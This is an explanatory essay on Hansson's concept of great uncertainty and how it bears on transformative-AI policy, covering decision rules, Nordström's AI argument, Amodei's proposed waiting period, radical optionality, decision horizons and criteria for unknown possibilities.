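# Sven Ove Hansson's Concept of Great Uncertainty and Decisions about Transformative AI

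## What great uncertainty is, and whether AI decisions involve it

Great uncertainty is a term from decision theory, the study of how people choose between options and how they should. It covers decisions in which the decision-maker is uncertain about more than the probabilities of the outcomes. She may not know what all her options are, what they could lead to, which experts to believe, or how to value the results. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, gave a systematic account of such decisions in 1996, with examples from environmental policy. He later applied the idea to nanotechnology.

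Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, looks like an obvious case of great uncertainty. Governments and companies have to decide how fast to build it, how to test it and what to let it do, and they lack much of the information they would want. However, Hansson built the concept on other cases, so applying it to transformative AI extends his work. Nordström (2021) applied it more narrowly, arguing in *AI under great uncertainty* that policy on AI in the public sector meets the definition.

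### Decisions with a complete table

Decision theorists usually write a decision as a table. Each row is an option, and each column is a "state of nature", a way the world might turn out that the decision-maker does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state, often as a number (a utility) for how good or bad the outcome would be.

In his textbook *Decision Theory*, Hansson (1994) classifies decisions by how much the decision-maker knows about the probabilities of the possible states of the world. In a decision under risk, she knows the probability of every state. Under uncertainty, she has partial knowledge of the probabilities. For example, she may know that the chance of rain is between 5 and 99 per cent. Under ignorance, she knows which states are possible but nothing about their probabilities. In later papers, Hansson uses "uncertainty" for both unknown and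 partly known probabilities. The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who proposed in 1921 to reserve "risk" for cases that people can quantify. Many authors therefore speak of "Knightian uncertainty".

Pure risk is rare outside games of chance. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004), people who say they are deciding under risk have usually chosen to simplify the problem by treating the probabilities as known.

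The textbook has an example about storing nuclear waste, with three storage methods and three states of nature. The utilities might reflect how much radiation would reach people. The last two columns list the worst and best outcomes of each method.

| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Worst outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −1 |
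| Method 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 | −900 | 0 |
| Method 3 | −20 | −50 | −110 | −110 | −20 |

If the probabilities were known, the standard approach would be to multiply each method's utility in each state by the probability of that state, add up the results, and choose the method with the highest total. If catastrophe and intrusion each have a 1 in 100 chance, method 1 is best, with an expected utility of about −3, against −16 for method 2 and −21 for method 3. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, method 2 is best, because its terrible outcomes then barely affect its total.

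Without probabilities, the decision-maker needs another kind of rule, and the textbook describes several:

- Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcomes are −100, −900 and −110, so a cautious decision-maker takes method 1.
- Maximax means choosing the option with the best best outcome. That is the 0 of method 2.
- Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an outcome and the best outcome available in the same column. The largest regrets are 50 for method 1, 800 for method 2 and 20 for method 3, so the choice is method 3.

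Three reasonable-looking rules thus lead to three different methods, which is a well-known difficulty with decisions of this type. Great uncertainty brings in a different one. Hansson's example stops at three states. Suppose, going beyond the textbook, that the planners have overlooked a fourth, in which the methods would score −100, −150 and −200. The regrets then look like this:

| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Overlooked state | Largest regret, three states | Largest regret, four states |
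|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Method 2 | 0 | 650 | 800 | 50 | 800 | 800 |
| Method 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

Adding the fourth column changes the minimax regret choice from method 3 to method 1. Planners who treat every state as equally probable make the same switch. Maximin and maximax still select the same methods, but only because of the numbers in this column. An overlooked state worth −300 under method 1 and −120 under method 3 would have reversed the maximin choice too. Maximin guards only against the worst outcome listed, despite its reputation for extreme prudence.

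All these rules, including expected utility, need a complete table. Under great uncertainty, the table is incomplete, and the decision-maker often cannot tell which parts are missing.

### The four components

Hansson (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty*, distinguishes four things that can be missing.

Uncertainty of demarcation means that the options are not well determined. Rows are missing from the table, or people disagree about which table to draw. Hansson's textbook again uses nuclear waste as the example, since engineers might discover the safest and cheapest way to dispose of it the year after it is buried.

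Uncertainty of consequences means not knowing what at least one option could lead to. For example, one proposal for slowing climate change is to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn point out in *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis* that even a thorough investigation would leave doubt about whether all the dangers had been identified. Conventional risk analysis offers little help here because it starts from a list of identified risks.

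Uncertainty of reliance concerns information that comes from other people. For example, a town council has to decide whether to close a well, but two toxicologists have given it opposite reports and nobody on the council can judge which is right. The decision table may have all its rows and columns, but the council cannot trust the entries.

Uncertainty of values means that the decision-maker has not settled the relevant values precisely enough to choose. A government might know exactly how much radiation each storage method would release in ten thousand years and still not know how much weight to give to people living then, compared with the taxpayers funding the repository now.

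A decision need not have all four. Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, says only that other types of information are lacking besides probabilities. He also claims that the effects of technologies nobody has yet built are in most cases subject to great uncertainty. His example is nanotechnology. Critics feared self-replicating machines and devices for controlling behaviour, but nobody knew whether such things were feasible or what they would look like. Past experience was little help in judging how people would react to them, and human reactions, through markets, politics and social conventions, largely determine how a technology develops. Enthusiasts' hopes for cheap solar energy and cures for major diseases were no better founded. Hansson observed that each camp played down the uncertainty in its own predictions while noticing it in the other's.

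### Hansson's later typology

Hansson returned to the subject in *Can Uncertainty Be Quantified?* (2022). Nordström, who used the article before it was published, lists six types of uncertainty from it. Factual uncertainty is about the state of the world, and possibilistic uncertainty is about what has been, is or will be possible. Interactional uncertainty is about dealings with other agents, and value uncertainty is about one's own values. Structural uncertainty is about how to structure and delimit the decision, and linguistic uncertainty is about what words mean. The published version has eight major types, according to Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi's (2022) *Introduction* to the journal issue in which it appeared.

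This typology partly renames Hansson's earlier division. Structural uncertainty covers most of what he had called demarcation, and possibilistic uncertainty covers most of what he had called consequences. Value uncertainty is largely unchanged. Reliance on experts is no longer a separate category, while language and the conduct of other agents are new ones. The six categories also include factual uncertainty, so the typology covers ordinary uncertainty as well as great uncertainty.

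The bigger change concerns formal methods. Hansson had introduced great uncertainty as the region that mathematical decision theory could not handle. The later article is less pessimistic. Andreoletti and colleagues report that many of the types allow both numerical and non-numerical formal treatment, though no single model captures all their properties. An analyst facing great uncertainty may therefore be able to put numbers on one part of a decision and have to argue in words about the rest.

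At least one further kind of uncertainty fits none of the six. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, separates epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from agentive uncertainty, where the agent has not decided something or has not decided it firmly enough. He describes a woman who plans to go to the gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a year's membership. If she controls her future behaviour, she can simply decide to go, and the membership is a bargain. Otherwise she should predict her behaviour as she would a stranger's, bearing in mind that most beginners give up. Hansson did not apply this distinction to AI companies, but a developer that promises today to stop training when a model reaches some danger threshold is in a similar position, and so is a regulator that must decide how far to trust the promise.

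### Deep uncertainty and the argumentative approach

Writers also use the term "deep uncertainty", but not always in the same sense. Hansson treats it as another name for great uncertainty, and Andreoletti and colleagues count both "deep" and "great" among the labels for severe uncertainty. Other authors use it more narrowly, for cases where the possible outcomes are known but nobody can assign probabilities to them. The difference matters because a family of computer-based methods is called "decision-making under deep uncertainty".

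In these methods an analyst builds a model, runs it with thousands of different combinations of inputs, and looks for the combinations in which a proposed policy fails. She then searches for a policy that does acceptably well across most of them, instead of one that is best in a single forecast. Researchers have proposed such methods for AI governance. A model for that purpose might vary the growth of computing power, the number of competing developers and the speed of regulation. Policymakers would benefit because they would not have to agree on a forecast. But someone has to choose the variables beforehand, and a harm that works through something outside the model will not appear in any run. A strange result may prompt the analyst to add variables, but she has to identify them herself.

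Hansson and the philosopher Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn propose an alternative, which they call the argumentative approach. *Introducing the Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis* (Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn, 2016) describes traditional decision theory as "reductive" because it has to disregard most types of uncertainty before formal analysis can begin. They grant that more elaborate tools, such as probability intervals, capture some aspects of uncertainty better, but say that the richer the representation, the harder it is to derive an unambiguous decision rule from it. They propose that analysts examine the arguments themselves: what people infer from what they know and do not know, and which value judgments the inference depends on. On the website Integration and Implementation Insights (2017), they connect this approach with democratic legitimacy, which they think requires a society that gives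 rational argument a large role. However, the approach does not rank the options, and two careful people can go through the same arguments and still choose differently.

### Nordström's argument about AI policy

Nordström, who works at the same institute as Hansson, applies the concept and the typology to governments deciding whether and how to use machine learning in public services. She bases her case on three features of AI.

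One source of uncertainty is that AI has no agreed definition. A regulator who cannot say what counts as AI does not know the scope of the problem or which options to consider. In the typology, this is linguistic and structural uncertainty. It is the weakest part of the case that AI decisions involve great uncertainty. Nordström herself cites John Danaher's reply that lawmakers have regulated energy and medicine, which are also vague concepts. And an agency that wants to buy a program for ranking job applicants can describe that program exactly without defining AI. The vagueness is a bigger problem when a legislature tries to write a single law for the whole field.

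The argument from unforeseeable outcomes is stronger. Developers often design AI systems to find solutions that the developers did not specify, and a system may learn a pattern that nobody meant it to use. Nordström mentions a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because the company found no way to stop it from favouring men. An explanation after the fact may show why a system reached a decision, but it does not tell an official beforehand what the system will do in a setting where nobody has tried it. Nordström cites Floridi and colleagues, who say that certainty about an application's safety would require testing it in all possible contexts. The same is true of medicines and bridges, and she concedes that AI is not unique here. She needs the stronger claim that officials face possibilistic uncertainty, meaning that they do not know which outcomes are possible. The Amazon case supports this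 claim only in part, since any competent buyer would now check for bias against women.

Nordström's remaining reason is the "pacing problem", the worry that technology moves so fast that rules are obsolete by the time they take effect. Policymakers also face interactional uncertainty, because they depend on the choices of the private companies that do most of the development. Even the guidance is hard to follow. Nordström cites a survey by Jobin and colleagues that found 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI by 2019. Speed means that the rows and columns of a decision table change while a regulator is still filling them in. It does not by itself leave the table incomplete, since the regulator might know every option and outcome and simply be late.

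Nordström argues that not all new technologies involve this much uncertainty. Engineers improved the combustion engine in small steps that people could foresee fairly well, and she expects better batteries to raise fewer unknowns for policymakers than agricultural biotechnology. The Internet's development was harder to foresee, and she thinks AI is closer to the Internet than to the combustion engine.

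### Does more information help?

Because Nordström classifies the uncertainty as great, she concludes that nobody can expect time or new information to resolve it. In one place she makes the stronger claim that more information will not even reduce it.

This does not follow. Hansson defines great uncertainty by what information is missing, not by whether anyone can find it. Nordström's reasoning is also circular here. She first argues that the uncertainty counts as great because its possibilistic part would remain even if definitions and agreements removed the rest, and then argues that the uncertainty will remain because it is great.

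There are also counterexamples. Hansson recounts that physicists have sometimes feared that a more powerful particle accelerator might create a new phase of matter and swallow the earth. Observation settled this uncertainty about what is possible, because particles with the same or higher energies strike the earth from space all the time. Similarly, an engineer who finds a new way of storing waste adds an option that was missing from the decision table. Nordström's own policy advice depends on this kind of learning, because she recommends making decisions in stages and revising them along the way. In that part of the paper, she allows that some of the uncertainty might diminish.

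A more modest claim is still defensible, namely that new information can rule out a possibility or add one, but cannot show that the list of possibilities is complete. Testing may establish that a model does not help with a particular kind of cyberattack, but the testers will still not know what they failed to test for. Nordström also makes the sensible point, taken from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, that acquiring more information may cost more than the better decision is worth. But the modest claim has quite different practical implications from hers. If information never helped, a government would have no reason to pay for evaluations or wait for their results, but if it helps without ever completing the list, the government has to ask in each case how much it would learn, how soon, and at what cost.

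### From narrow to transformative AI

Nordström limits her argument to narrow AI, meaning systems with a narrow goal such as winning at chess, although she thinks some of it could apply to general AI. She wrote in 2021, before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use. The argument needs several additions to cover transformative AI, and none of them comes from Hansson.

The usual definition of transformative AI is fairly clear, but it describes the technology by its effect on society and leaves open what the systems would be like. In a note to his 2004 paper, Hansson says that people had likewise described hypothetical nanotechnology devices only by their function, not their physical make-up. A regulator who knows only that a technology would transform the economy can't say which laboratories to inspect or what to look for there. This lack of detail about the systems seems a better basis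 for claiming structural uncertainty than the dispute over the word "AI".

The argument about outcomes depends on a claim about scale. A system that a public agency uses to sort benefit applications can do severe harm, but the agency's task limits that harm somewhat, and the agency can usually withdraw the system. Effects on the scale of the industrial revolution would have no such limits, and they might alter the institutions meant to notice and correct the damage. This claim is plausible, but it needs a separate argument because Nordström's examples do not establish it.

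The pace of decisions is more contested. Nordström cites Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, who expect that advanced AI would force governments to act much faster than usual while facing deep empirical and philosophical questions. She is not persuaded that this sets general AI apart, because the covid-19 pandemic also forced governments to make policy very quickly. The two cases are comparable in speed, but epidemics are a familiar kind of event, and governments in 2020 could choose from known measures such as quarantine, distancing and vaccines. With transformative AI, they would be short of both time and precedents.

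Her case also leaves out two of Hansson's original components. She does not try to show that policymakers cannot tell which AI experts to rely on, or that the relevant values are unsettled. Both problems seem more pressing for transformative AI than for a sorting program in a benefits office, but each needs separate evidence.

Even with these additions, the classification applies to particular decisions, not to AI as a whole. A hospital considering transcription software can measure the software's error rate on its own recordings and compare it with its typists' error rate, so its choice is close to a decision under risk. A government asked to permit the training of a system whose abilities its developers cannot specify in advance cannot list all the relevant possible states of the world, and probably cannot list all its options. Hansson's claim about technologies that nobody has yet built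 supports calling that a decision under great uncertainty, but the support weakens as people use the systems and learn what they do.

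## Deciding when the options and the scope are unsettled

Uncertainty of demarcation comes in two degrees. In the weaker one, which Hansson calls an unfinished list of alternatives, the decision-maker knows the purpose of the decision but may not have found all the options. For example, a company may want to prevent misuse of its model but not have thought of every safeguard. In the stronger one, which he calls an indeterminate decision horizon, it is unclear what the decision is about. This is the situation of a parliament whose members cannot agree whether they are debating the company's model, the whole industry or the future of paid work.

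### Three strategies for an unfinished list

Hansson's example is again nuclear waste. Under closure, the planners choose one of the known storage methods and treat the matter as settled. Under active postponement, they keep the waste in temporary storage and search for better methods. Under semi-closure, they bury the waste now but keep it retrievable, continue the search, and plan to reconsider. Semi-closure makes sense only if the first choice is reversible. There is also passive postponement, in which the planners wait without searching for better methods.

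Hansson does not think a decision-maker can generally pick a strategy beforehand, because choosing one is part of the decision. He offers five questions to help with that choice.

| Question | "Yes" counts against |
|---|---|
| Do all the known options have serious drawbacks? | Closure |
| Does the problem get worse with time? | Active postponement |
| Is the best reversible option significantly worse than the best option overall? | Semi-closure |
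| Is the search for new options costly? | Active postponement and semi-closure |
| Is there a substantial risk that people will not follow the search through? | Semi-closure and, in particular, active postponement |

The questions have no weights, and the answers can easily conflict. For example, serious faults in every known storage method count against burying the waste permanently, but the possibility that a later government might stop paying for the search for a better method counts against leaving it in temporary storage.

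### Amodei's waiting period

A recent proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, makes a good test case. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines US legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Companies already do this to some extent, but Amodei fears that models will soon build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

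*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal under which a company that has a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and that Amodei said this delay could grow over time.

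In Hansson's scheme, the wait postpones the decision whether to let each new model work on AI research. The postponement is active only if somebody uses the time to look for faults in the model or for safer ways of using it. The wait does not guarantee that, but Amodei also proposes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The rule about waiting is itself a semi-closure, since legislators would set the length of the wait now and expect an agency to revise it.

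Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors unsupervised. He also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because AI has great benefits. If he is right that both extremes have serious drawbacks, closure looks like a mistake. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China on an international slowdown. But his pause is also meant to buy time, so he is not arguing for closure either.

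The problem seems to get worse with time. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. Worsening would normally count against postponement, but here it happens because companies keep building stronger models, which a wait would slow down. A legally required wait for all American companies would reduce the difficulty, although companies abroad could carry on. A company that waited alone would mostly let its rivals catch up.

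Reversibility is harder to judge. Instead of waiting, a company could let the new model do research immediately under close monitoring, and withdraw it if something went wrong. But the company's engineers would still have the code the model had written, and they might not know which parts to distrust. The waiting rule is easier to reverse, because legislators can change the number of days.

The rule may still be much worse than the best option, because it gains little time. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures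 Project, so they are not independent. The estimated delays are also much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September, and Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary. But a longer wait would be just as reversible, so the estimates are an objection to the length of the wait and not to semi-closure itself.

The search would probably sacrifice little. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, and for the same reason little is lost by waiting. Amodei's wording covers only research that improves capabilities, so the new model could presumably help with safety research in the meantime. A longer wait would give more time but would also delay more of the benefits.

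The remaining question is whether people would complete the search. A company under pressure from a rival may shorten its tests or abandon the wait, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary, which is a good reason to require the wait by law. The answers to the five questions support a legally required wait with compulsory testing over a permanent ban on using models for research or no restriction, but they suggest that 60 to 90 days is too short.

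### Bans and open-weight releases

A legislature can repeal a statutory ban on developing some kind of AI, so how to classify the ban depends on its terms and the policies that accompany it. A permanent ban with no review is closure, while a ban that expires unless legislators renew it, combined with government funding for safety research, is closer to active postponement. In an example Nordström mentions, the European Parliament in 2021 invited the European Commission to consider a moratorium on facial recognition by public authorities in public spaces until, among other conditions, the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights. Such a moratorium would be a postponement with conditions for ending it.

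In practice, repeal may be difficult. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes tend to be "stickier" than people expect and that changing course can be costly. Repeal would also not recover the time lost or undo what other countries had built in the meantime.

An open-weight release is much harder to undo. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. Winter and Bullock note that a company with secure weights can delay a dangerous model's release, but a foreign power that steals the weights can use them as it pleases. A developer cannot recall published weights either, so releasing them is closure, even if the developer describes the release as an experiment. Offering the same model through the company's own servers would be semi-closure, because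 the company could later restrict or withdraw access, though it could not undo what users had already done with the model.

This does not make every open release worse than every ban. If a model is harmless, it does not matter much that nobody can recall it. Publishing the weights also keeps options open for users, who can go on running the model if the developer closes down or raises its prices.

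### Provisional decisions and who keeps them

Nordström recommends three "temporal strategies" for AI in public services, which she takes from Hirsch Hadorn. Officials can postpone a decision, make a provisional one and return to it later, or divide the problem into a planned sequence of decisions. A sequence can contain both postponements and provisional decisions. For example, an agency might start with one program in one office and decide in advance what it needs to learn before expanding.

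She warns against making postponement, whether active or passive, the only policy, because significant uncertainty will remain afterwards. Delays can also harm society. Her advice is sound even if information helps more than she allows, because a government will never have a complete list of options.

Nordström, citing Karin Edvardsson Björnberg, notes that provisional decisions can create further uncertainty and weaken people's commitment to carrying them out. A company that expects the government to drop a waiting rule next year has little reason to hire evaluators or redesign its research around the rule. Nordström proposes establishing criteria for revision. A law could state, for instance, which test results would let the agency lengthen or shorten the wait. Such criteria give companies something to plan around, but they may turn out to be wrong.

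Criteria do not help if the decision-maker ignores them when the time comes. This is the problem of agentive uncertainty, which Hansson illustrates with the woman considering a gym membership. He notes that people are often unsure whether they control their later choices or should try to predict them.

Another of his examples is a secret agent who decides that she will never talk under torture. Because of this decision, she volunteers for a mission with a high risk of capture, although she knows more secrets than the other candidates. Hansson thinks it would be more sensible for her to predict how she would behave under torture than to decide it in advance. But he does not recommend this in every case. A woman who drinks too much in a bar, telling herself that she cannot control what happens next, would do better to decide how she will act.

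An AI company that trains a risky model because it intends to stop if the tests go badly is in some ways like the secret agent. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but the company would have to make that choice under commercial pressure and perhaps on ambiguous evidence. Hansson holds that outsiders cannot decide for an agent and so always have to predict what it will do. Legislators should therefore ask what a company in that position is likely to do. They can also rely less on its resolve by giving someone outside the company the power to block a training run. Governments have the same problem, since a parliament that makes a provisional decision depends on later parliaments to revisit it.

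### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, have a whole strategy for keeping options open. They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently "when and if" it becomes clear that they need to. The strategy is radical in how much they would spend on it, which is an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital. They recommend that governments:

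- require AI companies to publish some safety information and report more sensitive information to a government agency, with independent audits later
- protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers, even if no one has broken the law
- share information about models between agencies and with allies
- fund government testing of frontier models and support independent evaluators
- set standards to protect model weights from theft
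- hire more technical experts, perhaps including a reserve corps to call on in an emergency
- write rules that they can update easily, including rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs.

They illustrate the need for flexible rules with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated such a definition much faster than the legislature could have passed a new bill.

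They also oppose broad federal laws that would stop American states from regulating AI before Congress sets its own rules. Congress passes few laws, only 27 in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse such a ban, which would in practice be closure in Hansson's terms. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei similarly wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas.

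Winter and Bullock do not cite Hansson, but their strategy resembles active postponement. Governments would put off substantive restrictions and use the time to prepare. However, Hansson's planners are looking for options that nobody has thought of, whereas Winter and Bullock mostly want governments to be able to carry out options that people already know about. For example, a government that knows about licensing cannot use it without engineers to run it.

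The strategy is weakest on Hansson's second question, whether the problem gets worse with time. Winter and Bullock take care not to lock in bad regulation, but leaving AI development alone can also close off options. A company may publish the weights of a dangerous model, or a country may come to depend on systems that it can no longer switch off. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Their conditional rules could act as a trigger, but somebody has to choose the trigger in time. They also promise that their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. Amodei's wait would deliberately slow companies down, so it would have to count as one of the restrictions that governments are preparing for, not as one of these measures.

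### What the decision is about

An indeterminate horizon is a deeper problem, because people who disagree about the subject of a decision will also disagree about the options. Hansson finds at least four horizons in the debate on nuclear waste. In the narrowest, the existing reactors are taken as given and the decision is how to dispose of their waste safely. In the second, the decision is how to produce energy, given the present system of distribution and consumption. The third covers how to organise the whole energy system, and the fourth how to organise society. Waste experts tend to prefer the narrowest horizon, the nuclear industry mostly prefers the second, and environmentalists generally prefer the two widest. Hansson regards all four as compatible with rational decision-making.

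A horizon also includes a time limit. The smoker who thinks only about one last cigarette has chosen too short a period, but a very long period makes a decision too complex to handle. Analysts often like narrow horizons because their mathematical models work better with them.

Hansson did not draw up horizons for AI. The following ones are an illustration modelled on his.

| Horizon | Question | Options that come into view |
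|---|---|---|
| One model's release | Given that the company has trained this model, how should it release it, if at all? | Delay, restricted access, more safeguards |
| One company's programme | Given its competitors, what should the company build next, and how fast? | A waiting period, more safety research, skipping a training run |
| The international race | Given that several countries want advanced AI, how should they manage the competition? | Export controls, a treaty, a joint pause |
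| The shape of society | What part should advanced AI play in people's lives? | Reserving some decisions for people, sharing the gains differently, leaving some systems unbuilt |

Suppose tests show a new model to be good at cyberattacks, and a rival will release a similar model next month. Within the narrowest horizon, delay achieves little, so the company may reasonably add safeguards and release the model. A common rule for all such models might be better, but it is not among the company's options. Lifland's dispute with Amodei is also partly about scope. Lifland argues that the United States' lead over China is too short for the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary. A slowdown that long looks like defeat if the decision covers only American policy, but it becomes a serious option if an agreement with China is possible. Amodei also supports coordination with China, but Lifland thinks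 he relies on it too little.

Hansson has two remedies, subdivision and fusion. Subdivision means getting the parties to accept that there are several decisions, each with its own horizon. Environmentalists would have to accept that the existing nuclear waste must go somewhere, and the nuclear industry would have to accept that waste is a legitimate argument in debates about energy and society. Fusion means choosing the narrowest horizon that includes all the original ones. His rule of thumb is to subdivide if all parties can agree on how, and otherwise to fuse. He finds wide horizons easier to defend but harder to think through. A wider horizon can include saving energy, for example, which may be better than any way of producing more.

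Subdivision should work for some AI decisions. People who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it can both accept that companies should monitor the models already in use. Nordström similarly suggests a "divide and conquer" approach, in which governments could adopt policies for AI in the public sector before they regulate AI in general. Subdivision is less likely to work for the next large training run, because critics will say that the real question is whether anyone should be doing such runs.

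Hansson's rule then requires fusion, which is not very practical here. The four horizons are nested, so the narrowest one that includes them all is the shape of society, and no institution has the authority to decide that. The rule also lets any party force the widest horizon on everyone else by refusing to subdivide. It seems better to treat the rule as a guide to discussion, and to let a regulator make a narrow decision if the regulator states which wider questions remain open.

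### Framing

Nordström also advises policymakers to watch how others have framed a decision before it reaches them. She is more concerned with frames as ways of making sense of a situation than with the narrower sense usual in decision theory. There, framing means describing the same choice in different but logically equivalent ways, which can change what people prefer. She argues that technology companies have presented AI as unavoidable and necessary for economic growth, and that governments therefore set out to permit as much as possible and regulate only to reduce risks. Even the phrase "AI solutions" implies that there is a problem and that AI will solve it. Officials could instead start by looking for areas where they do not need AI.

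Amodei's "speed limit" is also a frame, since it suggests a car that keeps moving. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, instead imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h when he ought to stop. This image restores the option of stopping, which the phrase "speed limit" tends to hide. But it leaves out the large losses that Amodei thinks stopping AI would bring, since a driver loses very little by stopping.

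## Reasoning about consequences nobody can list

A company may know that its new model could help criminals write malware but have no idea how likely that is, which makes this an unknown probability. The company may also face an unknown possibility, a consequence missing from its list because nobody has thought of it or knows whether it can happen. For Hansson, the main point about unknown possibilities is that the decision-maker has no complete list of consequences to consider. An unknown possibility can also be described as a consequence whose probability might or might not be zero, but he thinks that description misses this point.

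Other philosophers call this predicament "limited awareness". Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account when deciding, without further research or reflection. One of their examples is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people considered imported coal a viable alternative. Hydropower was arguably the right choice, but the people who chose it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it, coal's effect on the climate.

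### The atomic bomb and polywater

The builders of the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might start a reaction spreading throughout the atmosphere. Their calculations convinced them that they could neglect this danger. Hansson points out that they might just as well have worried about some other catastrophe nobody had thought of, which no calculation could have ruled out.

He makes the same point about genetic engineering with a series of increasingly specific worries, from "unforeseen catastrophic consequences" to modified AIDS viruses that spread like influenza. Scientists may be able to show that the last cannot happen, but that would not remove the general worry.

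Taking every such worry seriously would also be a mistake. In 1969, *Nature* printed a letter warning against the production of polywater, a supposed new form of water that might convert all ordinary water on earth and end life. Researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. If they had heeded the warning, they would not have tried to repeat the experiments, and we might still not know that there was nothing to fear.

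Almost any action could have terrible consequences by some route. Hansson's example is that raising the pensions of government officials might lead to a nuclear war. But he thinks a rational person sometimes takes unknown possibilities into account. Suppose someone wants to replace the common earthworm with a genetically altered species that aerates the soil better, and biologists have answered every specific objection. Hansson thinks it would still be reasonable to refuse, because there may be harms nobody has thought of.

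### Four criteria

Hansson offers a checklist of four factors for separating cases like the earthworm from cases like the pensions. He does not expect to find exact criteria.

- Asymmetry: one option involves much more uncertainty about its consequences than another. A higher pension might lead to war, but so might the present one.
- Novelty: unknown possibilities come mainly from new and untested phenomena.
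- No limits in space or time: the effects could spread widely or last indefinitely, like those of stable pesticides.
- Interference with complex systems in balance: ecosystems and the atmosphere, for example, may be impossible to restore after a major disturbance.

Asymmetry is necessary but not sufficient. When the uncertainty is serious, Hansson's advice is to avoid the options with more of it.

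Hansson did not apply the checklist to AI, but transformative AI seems to meet the novelty criterion. Physicists could draw reassurance about particle accelerators from cosmic rays, but there is no comparable natural test of machines that outperform people at most kinds of work. A model that barely differs from one already in wide use is not very novel. Developers also gain experience from each model, but that experience always comes from weaker systems than the next one.

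A developer can limit a model's effects in space by testing it on isolated computers, but releasing the model removes most of that protection. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini note that software is cheap to copy, so the number of capable AI systems could grow quickly.

Transformative AI would by definition disturb the economy, which Hansson considers a complex system. He thinks the criterion favors piecemeal economic reforms over drastic ones. The criterion fits AI less well than the other two do, because an economy is always changing and has already adapted to electricity and computers. But the criterion rests on the possibility of irreversible change, and a society that came to depend on AI for most of its work might not be able to go back.

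Asymmetry is harder to establish. People who refuse the new earthworm keep one whose effects they know, but forgoing advanced AI still leaves an unknown future, which might include a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. In a note to *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that sophisticated AI may reduce the risk that something else destroys humanity. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues that delay would not even help with safety. He expects progress in AI to produce the means of controlling a superintelligence, so slowing that progress would delay the solution too.

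Both options therefore have unknown consequences, but Hansson's criterion only requires that one has many more than the other. Without transformative AI, people would mostly face familiar threats with familiar institutions. Transformative AI would leave some of those threats in place, add new ones, and perhaps change the institutions. The asymmetry seems real if humanity as a whole is choosing, though smaller than in the earthworm case. Agar's argument would favour speed only if methods of control improve at least as fast as the systems become dangerous, which is one of the main things people disagree about.

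### Mere possibility arguments

In his paper on nanotechnology, Hansson examines what he calls mere possibility arguments, which rest only on what an action could lead to. In the negative form, A should not happen because it can lead to B, and B should not happen. In the positive form, A should happen because it can lead to B, and B should happen.

Such an argument is sometimes good enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to tell him it might be loaded, even without any reason to think so. It is less reasonable to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ just because they might prove toxic years later. The devices might also treat diseases better than existing therapies.

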